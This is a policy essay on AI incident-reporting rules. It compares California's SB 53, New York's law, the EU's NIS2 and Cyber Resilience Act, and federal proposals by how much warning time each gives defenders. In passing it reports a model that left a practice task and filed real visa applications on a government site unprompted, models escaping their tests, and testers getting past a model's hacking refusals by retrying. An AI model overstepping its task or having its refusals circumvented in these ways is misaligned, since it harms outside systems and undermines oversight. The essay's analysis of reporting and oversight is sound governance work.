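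### A clock that seldom starts

Suppose a ransomware group downloads GLM-5.3, runs it on its own machines and shuts down a hospital's network. Z.ai receives no record of this. The hospital can see the intrusion, but its computers may hold no evidence of which model the attackers used, or whether they used one. A reporting window could start if police seize the attackers' machines eight months later and tell Z.ai, but without such notice it never starts.

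An open-weight developer can detect some incidents in its own tests, where an agent might escape before the weights are public, and among customers who use the model through its own paid service. Companies such as Fireworks and Together, which run open-weight models for other people, could also notice misuse on their servers, but SB 53 does not require them to report it because they did not train the models.

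Members of the public can report to Cal OES, and a security firm that recovered an attacker's files might have useful information. But the form includes a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the Act's definition covers only frontier models. An attack with a smaller model does not strictly qualify, even if it kills someone, and Cal OES does not have to review what the public sends. The portal is therefore not a reliable way to detect attacks with open-weight models.

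### What a report could still achieve

A report about an open-weight model cannot lead to a ban or a withdrawal, and the model's refusals offer little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers mostly got round the refusals by trying again.

A report about an open-weight model is therefore useful as a warning to others. Software companies could learn from it which flaws attackers are using, and it could persuade other developers to test for the same ability before they publish their own weights. The warning might come early for some purposes, since models that fit on a gaming computer take up to a year to match the best ones.

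### Are duties on closed developers futile?

Requiring OpenAI or Anthropic to report incidents may seem pointless if anyone can soon download an equally capable model, because the capability will spread anyway and attackers will move to copies that nobody monitors. The companies with the best records would have to report while the worst misuse happened elsewhere. This argument applies Uren's doubts about restricting Mythos Preview to the reporting laws as well.

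This argument holds only if open-weight models catch up with closed ones, in the abilities attackers need, before defenders can use a warning. Reports must also have little value for other purposes, such as repairing the closed model. The evidence that open-weight models catch up quickly is fairly good for building exploits but weaker for attacks on whole networks.

The reply is that closed developers see new capabilities first. Closed models have consistently led in hacking ability since AISI began tracking it in 2023. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of general capability since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models 4 to 14 months behind. That comparison includes closed Chinese models, so it is only indirect evidence about open weights. Spending on computing also suggests that closed developers lead. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the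 Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

While that lead lasts, the only reports that can give warning before a capability spreads are those about closed models and those about incidents in an open-weight developer's own tests. But the reply justifies the present laws only if an incident happens early in the lag, the developer finds it quickly, the law requires a report, and an official passes the warning on. The record so far is poor on most of these conditions. Cal OES did not think the Hugging Face breach was reportable, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach.

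The reply is right about who can give a warning, but it does not show that the laws will produce one. The futility argument equates a short lead with no lead, but each day of delay matters more when the lag is shorter. The argument is correct about advance warning once the lag is shorter than the time a warning takes to arrive, which was 90 days in the earlier hypothetical case with a 15-day deadline.

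Even then, developers of closed models would have logs that show how attackers work, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. But skilled attackers would have good reason to leave monitored services for models they could run themselves. The number of reports might then fall simply because attackers had moved.

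## Which changes to the rules would gain the most time?

Cutting California's 15-day reporting window to 72 hours would bring a report forward by at most 12 days. Requiring developers to report incidents the law doesn't cover could give defenders a month or more of extra warning, and so could finding incidents sooner or passing warnings on faster. Politicians and AI companies proposed versions of most of these changes in 2026, but none had become law by early December.

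### A shorter window or a wider trigger

Governor Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 told state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws, with help from outside experts. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Khaberni, a Jordanian news site, says the deadline for an imminent catastrophic risk would be 24 hours.

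A 48-hour window would bring a report forward by at most 13 days, and by less if the developer already files early. The gain from a wider trigger can be much larger. In the earlier hypothetical case, the report arrives 90 days after the closed model's release with a 15-day window and on day 78 with a 72-hour one:

gain from the shorter window = 90 − 78 = 12 days

Now suppose the law does not cover this incident and the developer keeps quiet. Defenders learn nothing from it before open-weight models catch up, on day 122 if the lag is four months or day 213 if it is seven. Making the incident reportable, while keeping the 15-day window, would give them this much warning:

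gain from the wider trigger = 122 − 90 = 32 days, or 213 − 90 = 123 days

A wider trigger gains less time if the developer would have disclosed the incident anyway, as OpenAI did within a day in the Hugging Face case and after at least 29 days in the Medicare case. It gains the most when the developer would otherwise have said nothing, but nobody knows how many incidents developers have not disclosed.

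The length of the reporting window matters a great deal when weights are stolen. In the earlier example, the developer notices the theft on 2 March and the thief posts the weights online on 8 March, but SB 53 requires no report until 16 July. If the theft itself were reportable, a 15-day window would require a report by 17 March, which is 121 days sooner but still nine days after the weights appeared online. A 48-hour window would require one by 4 March, four days before they appeared.

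It is less clear which events California would add. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that Newsom's order asked for a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. The official announcement of the November report, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), promises wider incident reporting but doesn't list the new events. A definition limited to loss of control would still leave out thefts of weights by people and attacks that criminals direct a model to carry out.

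OpenAI proposed its own definition in August, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the definition would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise confidential information. That fits the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare breach, but probably not the German wiki, which anyone could edit.

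It would probably also leave out an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. The harm was trivial, but the model had moved from a test to a real government system without being told to.

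In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Ziosi and her co-authors say California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. This objection is weaker against wider reporting than against most AI rules, because the reports would give legislators the evidence they lack.

These proposals rely mainly on developers to report incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. Victims or security firms could report such an attack, but their reports would come too late to warn of the first open-weight model able to carry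 it out.

### Finding incidents sooner

OpenAI also asked California to make developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Discovering the incident after nine days instead of 45 would gain 36 days in the hypothetical case, and detecting the Medicare breach on the day it happened could have gained up to 54 days.

A duty to monitor would also stop careless companies from avoiding a deadline by failing to discover incidents. But OpenAI's version would cover only training and evaluation. Anthropic caught the spies it called GTG-1002 while they were using a released model, so OpenAI's version would not have helped it catch them sooner.

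Regulators would also need a way to check that the monitoring works. LaRoche points out that the state laws do not specify what evidence a developer must keep. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

Newsom's order also asked how to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice incidents that the company missed or preferred to ignore. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will commit to outside monitoring, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. But Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The November report suggests that the state could assign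 auditors itself.

Starting the reporting period earlier is a simpler change. California could copy Illinois and start it when the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In the bottling-plant case, this gained 28 days, more than twice what a 72-hour deadline gained. It doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed anything.

### Passing the warning on

If defenders hear of the hypothetical incident only through a yearly summary, they would hear on day 272, on average, after open-weight models have caught up. Requiring officials to pass a report on within seven days would move the warning to day 97. Defenders would then have 25 days before open-weight models catch up if the lag is four months, or 116 days if it is seven.

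The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the US bill would give large AI contractors 72 hours to tell the Defense Department about anything that poses an acute national security risk. The Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to inform two congressional committees. Those committees can't patch systems such as hospital computers, so a rule meant to gain preparation time would have to name other recipients, such as cybersecurity agencies, software makers and rival developers.

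The benefit of the deadline depends on what officials would have done without it. If Cal OES called the FBI on the day a report came in, and the FBI warned the right companies, a seven-day rule would add nothing.

### Reporting a capability before anyone is harmed

A dangerous capability can be reported before it causes an incident. In the hypothetical case, a public warning on release day would reach defenders 90 days before the incident report. If the developer found the capability in tests 30 days before release and reported it within 15 days, that would add another 15 days, for a total gain of 105 days.

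A bill introduced in the House on 25 June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Another bill, drafted by Anthropic, would give part of this duty to outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that they would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an "imminent enumerated risk". An evaluator that found alarming results early could therefore spend weeks finishing its assessment before the 72 hours began. The word "imminent" may also exclude a model that is merely much better at hacking than the last one.

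California could gain time by shortening a reporting deadline it already sets. Large frontier developers usually send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of internal use every three months. If a developer made an assessment on 15 April and the next summary was due on 1 July, requiring a report within 15 days would move the deadline forward by 62 days. But under SB 53, only staff with a specific need to know can see these summaries, so the extra time would help defenders only if the state could also warn them.

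Capability reports are weaker evidence than incidents. A model that breaks into a simulated network may fail against a company whose staff are actively defending theirs. If officials pass on every impressive test result, hospitals will start to ignore their warnings.

### What speed and breadth cost

In 2025, New York's governor and Legislature disagreed about how quickly AI developers should have to report incidents. Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a near copy of California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Her proposal gave developers 15 days and required a report only when an incident had definitely happened. The Legislature's bill gave them 72 hours and also required a report if they believed a threat was imminent. The compromise kept the 72-hour deadline and covered incidents that a developer reasonably believed had occurred, but it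 did not go as far as the Legislature's bill on imminent threats.

Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, said the result showed that California's law was "merely a first step". The provision on imminent threats might have given more warning time than the 12 days New York gained, because it could have produced a report before an incident.

The main argument for a longer window is that reports would be more accurate. In the bottling-plant case, the developer's logs on 1 March suggested that its agent had started the machine, but an old machine can also start by itself, so a report on 4 March might have been a false alarm. A 15-day window would not have solved this, because it would have closed on 16 March and the engineers did not finish their investigation until 29 March. If the window were long enough for every investigation to finish, reports would come too late to serve as warnings.

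Short deadlines can also take people away from stopping the attack. The distraction is probably small for a first report, since SB 53 requires little more than a date and a plain description. It grows if the law requires a root cause while the same engineers are still trying to shut an agent down.

A wide trigger mostly burdens the office that receives the reports. Newsom's announcement refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped their tests and exploited flaws elsewhere. A state office could read dozens of reports, but a rule that covered every attempted escape might produce far more, since OpenAI had to search billions of runs to find its past incidents. Open-source maintainers have already asked Anthropic to slow down its reports of software flaws. In August, Cal OES was still writing its procedures for serious AI incidents.

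### Reporting in stages

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022, a cybersecurity law, reduces the conflict between speed and accuracy by dividing the report into parts. It covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. At that stage it mainly has to state whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. It must send a fuller notification, with a first assessment of severity, within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report with the likely root cause within a month of that notification.

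The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 uses the same 24-hour and 72-hour stages for makers of software and connected devices. They must report severe security incidents, as well as product flaws that attackers are exploiting. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

These stages would suit the bottling-plant case. The developer would send an early warning by 2 March and a notification by 4 March, and could say in both that the cause was uncertain. The final report would be due by 4 April, six days after the engineers finished. California now lets developers amend their reports but doesn't require them to, so with a 48-hour window and no compulsory updates, the state might receive only a quick first report.

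The European laws also address two of the other delays. Under NIS2, an incident counts as significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption, even if it has not yet done so. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to inform affected users. It also requires the national team that receives a report to pass it without delay to its counterparts in countries where the product is sold, although the team can wait in exceptional circumstances.

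There has been little time to learn how well this works. EU countries had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and the following month the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to do so fully. The Cyber Resilience Act set 11 September 2026 as the start of its reporting duties. The preamble to NIS2 states that reporting should not divert staff from handling the incident. Whether early warnings reach other companies in time to help them is still largely untested.

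### The gains compared

The table applies each change separately, using the hypothetical case except where the row names another.

| Change | Gain | When it gains little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Officials pass reports on within 7 days, instead of only in a yearly summary | 175 days | Officials already warn people promptly |
| Developers disclose a dangerous capability at release, before any incident | 90 days | Tests miss the capability, or the developer already publishes it |
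| An unreported incident becomes reportable within 15 days | 32 days of warning with a four-month lag, 123 with a seven-month lag | The developer would have disclosed it anyway |
| Monitoring finds the incident in 9 days instead of 45 | 36 days | The developer already finds incidents quickly |
| The clock starts at reasonable belief (bottling-plant case) | 28 days | The developer recognises the incident at once |
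| The window shrinks from 15 days to 48 hours | 13 days | The developer already files early |
| The window shrinks from 15 days to 72 hours | 12 days | The developer already files early |

Sharing reports could gain the most time, but among the changes to incident reporting, requiring companies to report more incidents should come first. Officials can share only the reports they receive, and companies have little legal reason to look for incidents they don't have to report. Capability disclosures could gain a similar amount of time and don't require an incident to happen first, but the information they provide is less certain.

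A 72-hour reporting window becomes more useful than a 15-day one once the other delays have shrunk. If the developer took nine days to find the incident and 15 to report it, and officials took seven to pass it on, the warning would arrive on day 61. With a four-month lag, defenders would have 61 days left, which is less than the rough estimate of 71 days for writing, distributing and installing a patch. A 72-hour window would give them 73 days, which is just enough.

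### How soon could the rules change?

Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November recommendations, according to CalMatters. He wanted a special session so that the laws could take effect immediately. The legislative expert Chris Micheli thought this unlikely, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). The old Legislature's unfinished bills expired on 30 November, and the new one meets for a couple of hours on 7 December before breaking until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Becerra has promised to work for "full incident reporting".

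Newsom estimated that leaving the matter to his successor would delay it by five or six months (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026). Open-weight models could match one of today's closed models in that time.

No federal law or regulation requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines either. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Delo points out, however, that the task force is not a regulator.

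House committees had passed 11 AI bills by 17 September, including one that requires incident reporting, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting could win supermajorities after the November elections (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted in favour.

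A federal law could also reduce the time defenders have. Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and would override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If Congress defined reportable incidents as narrowly as California does now and also overrode state rules, shortening California's deadline or broadening its definition would not give the state earlier warning.
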